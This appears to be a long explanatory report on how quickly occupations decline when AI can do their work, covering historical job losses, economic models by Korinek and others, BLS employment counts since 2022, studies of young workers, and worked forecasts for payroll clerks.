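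Over the longer run, employment shifted most toward professional work. Deming and colleagues define this broadly to include managers, engineers, lawyers, teachers and doctors, and find that it grew from less than 10 percent of jobs in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024. Its growth since 1970 has fully offset the decline of manual and factory work.

Britain's hand spinners are a difficult case for the claim that shrinking many occupations at once causes no lasting mass unemployment. Many parishes still had too little work for women about sixty years after the first spinning machines appeared. The claim is safer for countries with modern labour statistics than for the industrial revolution, when nobody counted the unemployed.

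### The argument that AI closes the exits

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks the past may be a poor guide because earlier machines left people with other skills that employers valued. In UVA Darden's *The AI Takeoff and Future of Work*, he argues that automating physical labour made mental labour more valuable, and that computers then automated routine mental work slowly enough for new jobs to appear. *Five Misunderstandings About AI's Labor Impacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each past technology automated only some human skills, and workers moved to occupations that used the others. If AI and robots eventually cover all the skills, workers will have no other occupations to move to.

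Job losses could be large well before that point. Farming's share of employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade. If AI halved the professional share in ten years, that share would fall by about 22 points, more than five times as fast. The losses would also hit the group that took in most of the people leaving factories. Nobody has shown that AI will do this, but language models are most useful for professional work, whereas the machines that replaced farm and factory workers were of little use in offices.

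*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of one of Korinek's talks, adds that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. Jobs appeared because human labour was the scarce input in production, so anything that made the economy richer increased demand for workers. Before the industrial revolution, land was the scarce input and labour was cheap.

Korinek and Suh modeled this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do everything people can. In their model, people can do every task and machines can do a growing share of them. A simplified version shows why wages might collapse before machines can do everything. Suppose that an economy has 100 workers and 300 machines, that it needs all tasks in equal amounts, and that a worker and a machine produce the same output on any task machines can do.

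- If machines can do half of the tasks, the other half would need 200 workers for the economy to use all its capacity. There are only 100, so employers compete for them and wages are high.
- If machines can do 80 percent of the tasks, the rest need only 80 workers. The other 20 have to compete with machines. Since any of them could replace any of the 80, no employer has to pay more than a machine would cost for the same work.

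In this example, automation raises wages until it covers 75 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, wages drop to the machine's level, even though a fifth or more of tasks may still need people. Pay across an economy can therefore rise for a long time and then fall quickly, which fits the history of elevator operators, whose employment grew before it collapsed.

More machines delay the turning point, because a larger economy needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do. With 900 machines, it would come at 90 percent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), also by Korinek, calls this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages fall if AI learns new tasks faster than companies build the equipment that makes the remaining human tasks valuable, though in one scenario they later start to rise again.

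In the model, pay collapses but everyone still works, much as handloom weavers kept weaving while their earnings fell. The model also treats workers as interchangeable, which probably makes the collapse sharper than a real one would be. Displaced accountants could not all become nurses, so nurses' pay might hold up for years after accountants' pay had fallen.

### How much new work appears

The usual reply is that forecasters can list the jobs a technology will remove but not the ones it will create. The best-known evidence comes from David Autor, Caroline Chin and two co-authors, who compared the lists of job titles that the Census Bureau has kept since 1940. They estimated that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles that did not exist in 1940, and that the share among professionals was 74 percent (reported by Esposito and Zhang). Bank of America used the figure in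 May 2026 to argue against fears of an AI jobs collapse (Lichtenberg 2026, *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*).

The 60 percent turnover took 78 years. If new titles displaced old ones at a constant rate, that is a little over 1 percent of employment a year. If AI eliminated 2 percent of jobs every year, new kinds of work appearing at that pace could not replace them all, though hiring more people in old occupations could still replace many, as happened in the 1960s.

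New titles are also a rough measure of new work, because a clerical revision of the list can create a title and a job can change completely while keeping its old one. Esposito and Zhang used Autor's data to estimate how much employment in each census year was in titles added over the previous decade, and compared their results with those of an earlier study by Jeffrey Lin, which used different lists.

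| Census year | Autor and co-authors' data | Lin |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 11.4% | 4.4% |

The two sources differ even on which decade produced more new work. They support the claim that much new work appeared over the century, but not a precise estimate of how fast it appears.

Esposito and Zhang compared new work with job losses from 1990 to 2018. New job titles accounted for about 32 million full-time jobs in 2018. Shrinking occupations had lost 11 million jobs, or 30 million when measured against average employment growth. New work was therefore about one to three times as large as the losses, depending on the definition. These totals don't show that technology caused the losses or the new work, or that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Lin found that new work is concentrated in dense cities with skilled workforces, which suggests that many of the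 people who lost jobs did not get the new ones.

This evidence doesn't refute Korinek's argument, because all of it comes from a time when machines could not do most new jobs. The question is whether AI will be able to do a new job soon after someone invents it. Tawil's map of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts Korinek among "the alarmed" and Autor among "the excited". It sorts them by two questions, one of which is how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear.

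Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist, expects new jobs in work that people want other people to do. Imas says any forecast should begin by asking what AI will make scarce (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and answers that it will be human contact, according to The New York Times' *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*. For example, there are more baristas than ever, even though home espresso machines are common.

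Recent data give this idea limited support. Deming and colleagues found that low-paid service jobs such as food service, cleaning and personal care stopped growing as a share of employment in the early 2010s. They attribute this mostly to rising wages in a tight labour market. If AI displaced many office workers, the wages of baristas and carers would probably fall, and these occupations could grow again. But a displaced accountant who took one of these jobs would fare much worse than a farm labourer's children did when they moved to factory work.

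### Sudden and gradual change in one model

How quickly AI displaces work may matter as much as how much it displaces. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent if AI improves suddenly, but by about a quarter of a percent if the same gain takes seven years. Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, which recruits people to help train AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that AI creates work.

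The simulated gain is a 50 percent improvement in how much work AI does with a given amount of computing and a 25 percent cut in the effort needed to start a new project. When AI improves, firms immediately need fewer hours of work to make what they already sell. Cheaper products should sell in larger quantities, but finding customers, expanding and developing new products take time, so hours fall in the meantime. In the sudden case, real wages also fall by 9 percent at first, and hours recover after about three years.

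The table shows the largest fall in paid hours under different assumptions about how fast AI improves and how fast firms can expand sales of existing products.

| Speed at which existing products expand | Gain arrives at once | Over two years | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Halfway to the new level in 3.5 years (main case) | 4.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Immediately | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0 |

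Almost all of the loss comes from assuming that firms expand slowly. If they could expand at once, even a sudden gain would barely affect hours worked. The loss depends mostly on how quickly AI improves if firms do expand slowly. Esposito and Zhang assume that AI spreads over seven years because the share of workers using it has risen at about that pace. But the share of people using a chatbot for a few tasks is a weak measure of how fast AI becomes able to replace labour, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have been doubling every few months.

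The size of the improvement matters too, and the simulated one is small, at 50 percent over seven years, or about 6 percent a year. AI does a fifth of all tasks at the start and, according to the model's equations, only about a quarter afterwards. So the 4.6 percent fall in hours, equal to nearly 8 million American jobs if it all came as lost jobs, results from AI taking over roughly one task in twenty. A faster or larger change would cut hours by more, so the reassuring result for the gradual case applies only to a change of this size.

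Other assumptions in the model make the recovery more likely. Checking AI's work on a task always takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, however good AI gets, so firms always need people. AI does no larger a share of the work on new products than on old ones, which rules out Korinek's worry that it would quickly take over the new jobs too. Workers are interchangeable, so a displaced claims processor can start at a new company the next day. Wages adjust until everyone who wants work at the going rate has it, so people work shorter hours but are never unemployed.

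In the model's main case, hours worked are 0.3 percent above their old level after fifteen years. If people take more time off as they get richer, hours are still about half a percent below that level and have not recovered after 25 years. The model treats the whole population as one household that owns the companies and the computers, so everyone shares the gains. In reality, a laid-off worker who owns no shares would not be working less by choice.

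Some historical evidence suggests that job losses come first and new jobs later. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms cut about a million more jobs a year than they added. In the industries most exposed to automation patents, existing firms had clearly fallen behind by 1982. New firms in those industries seemed to make up part of the loss by 1998, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

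Statistics can also make a temporary loss look worse than it is. Government surveys record a closed department quickly, but self-employed founders and contractors may take years to appear on a payroll. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if new work took an average of one to three years to enter the figures, the quarter-percent dip in their gradual case would look like 0.6 to 1 percent, and the recovery would seem to take up to twelve years instead of seven.

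## What has happened to the most exposed occupations since 2022?

The United States has had no sudden, economy-wide loss of jobs since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but several occupations whose work AI can do have shrunk. The fastest declines are in small occupations that were already disappearing. The largest loss of jobs is in customer service, which had been growing for years.

### The official counts

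The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* with its latest projections. According to TechInformed, the top category contains 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers. Being in that category doesn't mean that an occupation is about to vanish.

The newest counts are for May 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The table compares them with counts from one to three years earlier. The earlier count for credit authorizers, who check applicants' credit histories and approve charges, is calculated from the 26.2 percent fall reported in the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*. The earlier count for secretaries is calculated from their loss of 31,030 jobs in a year.

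| Occupation | Earlier count | May 2025 | Change | Half-life | Half-life, 2011–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 96,520 (May 2022) | 58,430 | −39% | 4 years | 8 years |
| Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | about 16,300 (May 2022) | 12,030 | −26% | 7 years | 7 years |
| Customer service representatives | 2,858,710 (May 2023) | 2,595,750 | −9% | 14 years | – |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1,737,820 (May 2024) | 1,706,790 | −2% | 38 years | – |

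Telemarketing jobs are disappearing about as fast as photo-processing jobs did during their steepest decline, and credit authorizer jobs nearly as fast as telephone operator jobs have since 2002. Customer service is shrinking more slowly than occupations that a technology has clearly displaced, which typically halve in ten years. But it is far larger than any of those occupations, and it lost 263,000 jobs in two years, more than two and a half times the number of elevator operators the country had at their peak.

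Employment among translators is harder to measure because many work freelance, and the Bureau's survey leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau found 52,060 interpreters and translators in May 2025. The labour economist Gad Levanon compares each occupation's growth with that of the industries that employ it, and considers translators and graphic designers the clearest cases of decline from generative AI. Levanon still treats the measured declines as upper bounds, since a translator who leaves a company to work freelance drops out of the survey.

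Software developers, one of the occupations people most often expect AI to replace, have grown in number. There were 1,687,890 in May 2025, and by Levanon's adjusted figures the occupation grew by about 2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The number of computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design, fell to 92,230. The numbers of web developers and software testers also fell. Part of the programmers' decline comes from employers relabelling them as developers, and coding to a specification is also the easiest kind of programming to send abroad.

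### Why three years make a poor trend

The half-lives in the table are descriptions of a short period, and a slightly different period can give a very different answer. Customer service shows this best. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) republishes a yearly household survey that counted 1,928,000 full-time customer service representatives in 2025. The half-life depends on the year the count starts from:

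| Starting year | Full-time representatives | Half-life up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,863,000 | none, because the number grew |
| 2022 | 2,097,000 | 25 years |
| 2023 | 2,157,000 | 12 years |
| 2024 | 1,936,000 | about 170 years |

Employers added nearly 300,000 of these workers in two years and then shed most of them in one year. Some of the jump is probably sampling noise. Even so, a comparison that starts in 2023 includes the end of a hiring boom as well as any effect of AI.

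The employer survey shows a smoother decline partly because the Bureau bases each count on six half-yearly rounds of answers about how firms divide their staff among occupations. The May 2025 count uses rounds from November 2022 to May 2025, so a change that began in 2025 barely affects it. The survey could therefore be missing a recent acceleration in the decline.

Sampling error adds uncertainty to the counts for small occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the standard error of its 2021 count of credit authorizers at 2.5 percent. If the 2022 and 2025 counts are about as uncertain, the occupation's half-life could be anywhere from five and a half to nine years.

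History is another reason for caution. The half-life of elevator operator jobs was about 35 years in the 1950s and nine in the 1960s, so a 1960 forecast based on the previous decade would have been about four times too long. Photo-processing jobs were still increasing in 2004, a year after digital cameras overtook film.

### Which declines began earlier

Credit authorizers are the weakest evidence that generative AI is eliminating occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 79,400 of them in 2002 and 51,240 in May 2011, and their number has halved about every seven years since then, with no visible change in pace in 2022. Older software and the decline of manual credit checks presumably eliminated most of these jobs. Higher interest rates also reduced lending in 2022 and 2023, and Levanon finds that the effect of automation on lending jobs can't be separated from the effect of that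 drop.

Telemarketers were also in decline long before ChatGPT, from 419,740 in 2002 to 258,060 in May 2011 and 96,520 in May 2022. A national do-not-call list opened in 2003, and many companies moved their call centres abroad. But the decline has been faster since 2022. If it had continued at its 2011–2022 pace, about 73,800 telemarketers would have been left in May 2025, about 15,400 more than there actually were. So roughly 40 percent of the loss since 2022 goes beyond the earlier trend, and AI may be responsible for some of that. The decline had already been accelerating before 2022, though, so even this share may be too high.

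Customer service is the strongest case because employment went from growing to shrinking. The Bureau counted 2,067,700 representatives in May 2005 and 2,858,710 in May 2023. By Levanon's adjusted figures, the occupation grew by 3.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and shrank by 4.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Bookkeeping clerks and office supervisors show the same reversal. Chatbots and self-service websites are an obvious explanation, but heavy hiring during the pandemic and offshoring could also have contributed. Levanon concedes that the method can't show that the reversal began when generative AI arrived, and that offshoring or a change of job title would look the same in the data.

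Most AI exposure rankings put clerical work high, yet the number of secretaries of all kinds has held up better since 2023 than it did before the pandemic. Levanon suspects that earlier office software already took over the routine part of the job, leaving work that needs judgement. Growth in health care employment is also raising the number of medical secretaries. The Daily Herald reports that 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI lost 0.2 percent of their jobs in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Without medical secretaries, the loss was 1.6 percent, the same as the year before. At that rate, employment in the other 17 occupations would halve in about 43 years.

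More broadly, Levanon finds that exposure scores have been poor predictors of decline. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, one widely used score had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth, so the more exposed groups tended to grow slightly faster, and another had almost no correlation. Managers, engineers and lawyers score high and have kept growing. Levanon argues that the jobs at risk are those that employers can reduce to a procedure and check afterwards, which would explain why programmers declined and developers didn't. The rule is plausible, but Levanon already knew the results when devising it. A fairer test will be whether the numbers of claims adjusters, compensation specialists and cost estimators, which are still flat or rising, start to fall within two or three years, as Levanon predicts.

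### The gap among young workers

The most discussed evidence concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP that covered 3.5 to 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group by age.

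Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while it rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for all occupations.

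The number of young workers in exposed occupations is falling at a rate that would halve it in about 21 years, or in about 12 years relative to their peers. The number of young telephone operators fell much faster in the 1930s, halving in about seven years while the number of older operators grew.

So far, employment among these young workers has fallen while their base pay has hardly moved, unlike the handloom weavers, who lost most of their pay long before their jobs. The pay data leave out bonuses and shares.

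Critics have offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations started falling between those dates. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each explanation by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table gives the shortfall in employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed.

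| What the comparison takes into account | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8, not distinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates does not change the result, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not suit office jobs. Adjusting for education changes the result a great deal, but it is hard to interpret why. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may do best at exactly what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

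Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home, but by November 2022 they had returned to their old position relative to other occupations. They have since dropped about 17 points below it, so a return to normal after the pandemic can't account for the recent decline.

A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the difference between the two sources mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey. The direction of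 the finding seems fairly safe, since other researchers see similar patterns in government records, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

### Why hiring falls first

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Departures fell in both the most and least exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed as in the least exposed. Employers who reduce staff through attrition leave vacancies unfilled, many of which would have gone to beginners.

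Hiring of beginners can fall much more sharply than total employment. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of whom leave each year, and employers normally hire 100 replacements, 40 of them under 26. Then AI makes the staff a little more productive, so employers hire only 80 people, and all 20 of the jobs they leave unfilled would have gone to beginners. Total employment falls by 2 percent that year, which few people would notice, but the number of openings for beginners falls by half.

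Workers also age out of the 22–25 group within four years, so its size depends almost entirely on recent hiring. A group of workers in their forties can stay the same size for years while employers hire hardly anyone.

AI may also be better suited to beginners' work than to that of experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Junior staff have mostly codified knowledge, and firms often give them tasks that someone else can check. There is some evidence for this explanation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly use the AI model Claude to do tasks for them, but not in those where they mainly use it as an aid. This pattern is harder to explain by interest rates or remote work.

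However, AI may not be the cause of a drop in hiring. American employers overall have hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, and such a slowdown hurts newcomers most. It would particularly affect graduates, who enter the labour market at about 22 and often go into exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21.

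### Studies that find little effect

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they cover different age groups. SIEPR's review reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. It also cites an October 2025 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, as evidence that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable. Both results cover workers of all ages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little change for workers as a whole. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even large job losses among them barely change the total.

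Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, uses the same kind of total to make the sceptical case. The share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is close to its record, and software developers are a growing share of the workforce even though AI now writes much of their code. Smith suggests that AI is creating work as well as removing it, for instance in deciding what software to build and checking the result. That may be right, but we can't tell from these totals whether AI or the rest of the economy created those jobs.

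Other researchers compare people or firms that use AI with those that don't, which comes closer to isolating its effect. A large Danish study described by SIEPR linked workers' use of AI to records of their employers, and found that AI changed how they spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings. Among American firms that bought AI services, employment grew by 10 percent in the following two years. The American result is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing companies are more likely to buy new tools. The Danish result is more persuasive, but it measures people who used AI as an aid, and workers whom AI has replaced would not be among them.

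According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report found that AI had so far affected hiring and entry more than existing jobs, as in the American payroll data. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect, partly because firms still make only modest use of AI. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, analysed by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI, mostly in support functions such as administration. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

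## What do past speeds imply for forecasts about AI?

AI has been able to do office work for too short a time to show how long an occupation lasts once AI can replace it, but past cases can give forecasters a starting estimate. A forecaster chooses which past cases to use (the reference class), judges when AI will be mature in the occupation, and applies a range of half-lives to the years after that.

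### A forecast for payroll clerks

Payroll and timekeeping clerks collect workers' hours, calculate their pay and correct mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 159,600 of them in 2025. Their work is digital and mostly follows written rules, so the closest past cases are office occupations that computers displaced, such as file clerks and word processors. Employment in these occupations typically halved in about ten years. The number of cotton handloom weavers, one of the fastest cases, halved in about five years, while the number of bank tellers has been falling since 2010 at a rate that would halve it in about twenty. A reasonable range for the number of payroll clerks to halve is therefore five to twenty years, with ten as the middle estimate.

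The date of maturity is harder to estimate. In October 2026, the best AI models scored 65 percent on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Payroll is more routine than that, so AI might be reliable enough for it by 2027. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues 2026), the MIT study of text-based tasks, projects that AI will do most such tasks adequately by 2030. But payroll needs greater reliability, because a company that paid one worker in twenty the wrong amount would soon go back to its clerks. On the same trend, failures would fall to 1 percent in the second half of the 2030s, so 2037 can serve as the late date.

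If M is the year AI matures and h is the half-life, and the number of clerks stays the same until M, then

year when half the jobs have gone = M + h

year when 90 percent have gone = M + 3.3 × h

Each cell in the table gives the year when half the jobs have gone, followed by the number of clerks left in 2035.

| AI mature in | Half-life 5 years | Half-life 10 years | Half-life 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
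| 2027 | 2032; 53,000 | 2037; 92,000 | 2047; 121,000 |
| 2030 | 2035; 80,000 | 2040; 113,000 | 2050; 134,000 |
| 2037 | 2042; 160,000 | 2047; 160,000 | 2057; 160,000 |

The fast case (top left) reaches 90 percent in about 2044, the typical case (centre) in 2063, and the slow case (bottom right) in 2103.

How much each unknown matters depends on the question. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the date of maturity accounts for about two-thirds of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in how many clerks will be left in 2035, because the decline doesn't start until AI is mature. It accounts for only about 30 percent of the variance in when half the jobs will have gone, and 4 percent of the variance in when 90 percent will have gone. The speed of decline accounts for most of the rest. These shares depend on the ranges chosen. If the late date for maturity were 2047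 instead of 2037, the 30 percent would rise to about two-thirds.

All nine cases assume that AI does displace payroll clerks. Suppose there is an even chance that it doesn't, and that employment would then stay the same. The expected number of clerks in 2035, taking the typical case as the alternative, is

0.5 × 113,000 + 0.5 × 160,000 = about 136,000

The Bureau's projection of 134,300 is consistent with a slow decline that is certain to happen, but also with even odds of a typical decline or none. The difference would matter to a clerk deciding whether to retrain.

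### Which cases get into the sample

People remember elevator operators because the occupation vanished. Few occupations shrink by half in a decade, so a forecaster who relies on famous cases gets a sample of unusually fast declines.

Leaving out declines that are still under way further biases the sample toward fast ones. Suppose substitutes for five occupations all matured thirty years ago, and the occupations have half-lives of 5, 8, 12, 20 and 40 years (invented figures). Only the first two would have lost 90 percent of their workers by now. A historian who studied only vanished occupations would find a median half-life of 6.5 years, although the median for all five is 12. Including the unfinished declines, with half-lives estimated from the worker counts so far, corrects for this, as with film projectionists.

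Occupations that survived a threatening technology are the easiest to miss, because histories tend to cover the ones that disappeared. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song, Brand and colleagues, plots occupations' exposure to language models against the Bureau's ten-year projections. Among occupations with similar exposure, projected changes in employment ranged from a fall of about 40 percent to a rise of about 40 percent. Statisticians and information security analysts, for example, were highly exposed but projected to grow. These projections could be wrong, but exposure has also been a poor guide to actual employment since 2022.

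Those three biases make disappearance look faster or more likely than it usually is. The record could also mislead in the other direction, for two reasons. Many specialised jobs disappeared inside the census's leftover categories, where nobody measured how quickly they vanished. And many threatened occupations survived because the machine could do only some of their tasks, a limit that may protect fewer occupations from AI than from a cash machine.

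### What published forecasts assume

The appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* describes the six steps the Bureau of Labor Statistics follows to make its projections. The Bureau projects the labour force, then uses a model of the whole economy to forecast growth. From that it estimates what consumers, businesses and governments will buy, how much each industry must produce, and how many workers each industry will need. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations using the present mix of staff, which analysts adjust by hand where they expect technology to change it.

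Analysts therefore account for AI in the occupational forecasts largely through their own judgement, and the results are cautious. The Bureau projects that telemarketers will lose 13,000 jobs between 2025 and 2035, but they lost 38,000 in the three years to May 2025. Customer service representatives are not among the 30 occupations it expects to decline fastest, which means it expects them to lose no more than 13.7 percent of their jobs in ten years. They lost 9 percent in the last two. Some of the recent losses probably came from the end of a hiring boom, but the projections assume that these declines will slow sharply.

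Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs within five years. For that to happen by 2030, employment in those jobs would have to halve in five years even if AI had been mature in 2025. Junior office workers are a far larger group than any that has shrunk that fast. If AI matures in 2027, employment would have to halve in three years. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has been falling at a rate that would take about 21 years to halve it.

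*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market. The headline goes too far, because the lack of a significant effect by 2026 doesn't refute a warning about 2030. It does mean that most of the predicted job losses would have to happen in the four years before 2030.

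*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper that McCrory also coauthored, models three scenarios up to 2030. In the modest one, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Most still have jobs, partly because some displaced workers find work in other occupations. In a survey for the paper, the median American adult expected something milder, with cognitive employment falling by 4 percent by 2030.

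The table converts these forecasts into half-lives.

| Forecast | Group | Predicted change | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Junior office jobs | −50% within five years | 5 years |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Word processors and typists | −34.4%, 2025–2035 | 16 years |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Telemarketers | −21.4%, 2025–2035 | 29 years |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Payroll and timekeeping clerks | −15.9%, 2025–2035 | 40 years |
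| Median American adult, in Korinek and colleagues | Cognitive workers | −4% by 2030 | about 70 years |

Surveys of AI researchers cover when machines could do people's work, not when occupations will vanish. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116.

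The 69-year gap between those dates mostly shows that people answer differently when they picture whole jobs instead of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the two dates ought to be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the gap as the time employers will need to adopt the machines, saying that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's wording, which AI Impacts has published, included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

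The date for occupations has also moved a great deal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, put it 122 years away, in 2138. The 2022 survey put it in 2164, and the 2023 survey in 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and finds that the median expert in the 2023 survey considered full automation 20 percent likely by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace recommends treating all these answers as rough estimates. They are best used as evidence about the date of maturity and contain almost no information about how fast jobs would disappear afterwards.

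Newer forecasts give earlier dates for advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power put the arrival of artificial general intelligence in the 2030s.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, come closest to separating how mature the technology is from how fast occupations decline. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and counted AI as having an ability only if it could perform as cheaply and reliably as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public what would follow in each scenario.

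In the rapid scenario, the experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. That is about 6 percent of present employment, twenty years after AI had matured in much office work. Because this is a net loss, many more people could lose one job and find another.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of what capable AI would do to it, and less from how fast they expected AI to improve. In a survey by Anthropic, more than half of its staff but only 5 percent of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment,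 and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Unlike Karger's experts, the two groups seem to disagree more about how soon AI will mature than about its consequences. The payroll example suggests one reason the surveys differ, since the timing of maturity matters most for forecasts about 2030 or 2035, and the speed of decline matters most for forecasts about 2050.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

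In 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Fading Traditions* listed the ten jobs expected to shrink fastest by 2005. At least three of them, computer operators, typists and sewing machine operators, were among the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018. The list projected a 33 percent fall in the number of typists, a rate that would halve it in about 19 years if the projection started from 1994, as the Bureau's did. From 1999 the number of typists actually halved every eight years.

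Bank tellers were fourth on the list, with a projected loss of 152,000 jobs, or 27 percent, which would have left about 410,000. There were about 550,000 in 2010, and at the average rate of decline since then, the number would have reached 410,000 in about 2018. The forecast got the direction right but was about 13 years too early. The list also included private household workers, but the 2000 census stopped counting them separately, so census data can't be used to check that forecast.

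Frey and Osborne's well-known 2013 study put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The study estimated what computers could technically do, but many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. Total employment instead grew 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025. Some of the study's rankings look good. It rated telemarketers as one of the most vulnerable occupations, and their number fell 77 percent between 2011 and 2025, although offshoring and the do-not-call list probably caused much of that.

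Forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
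| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

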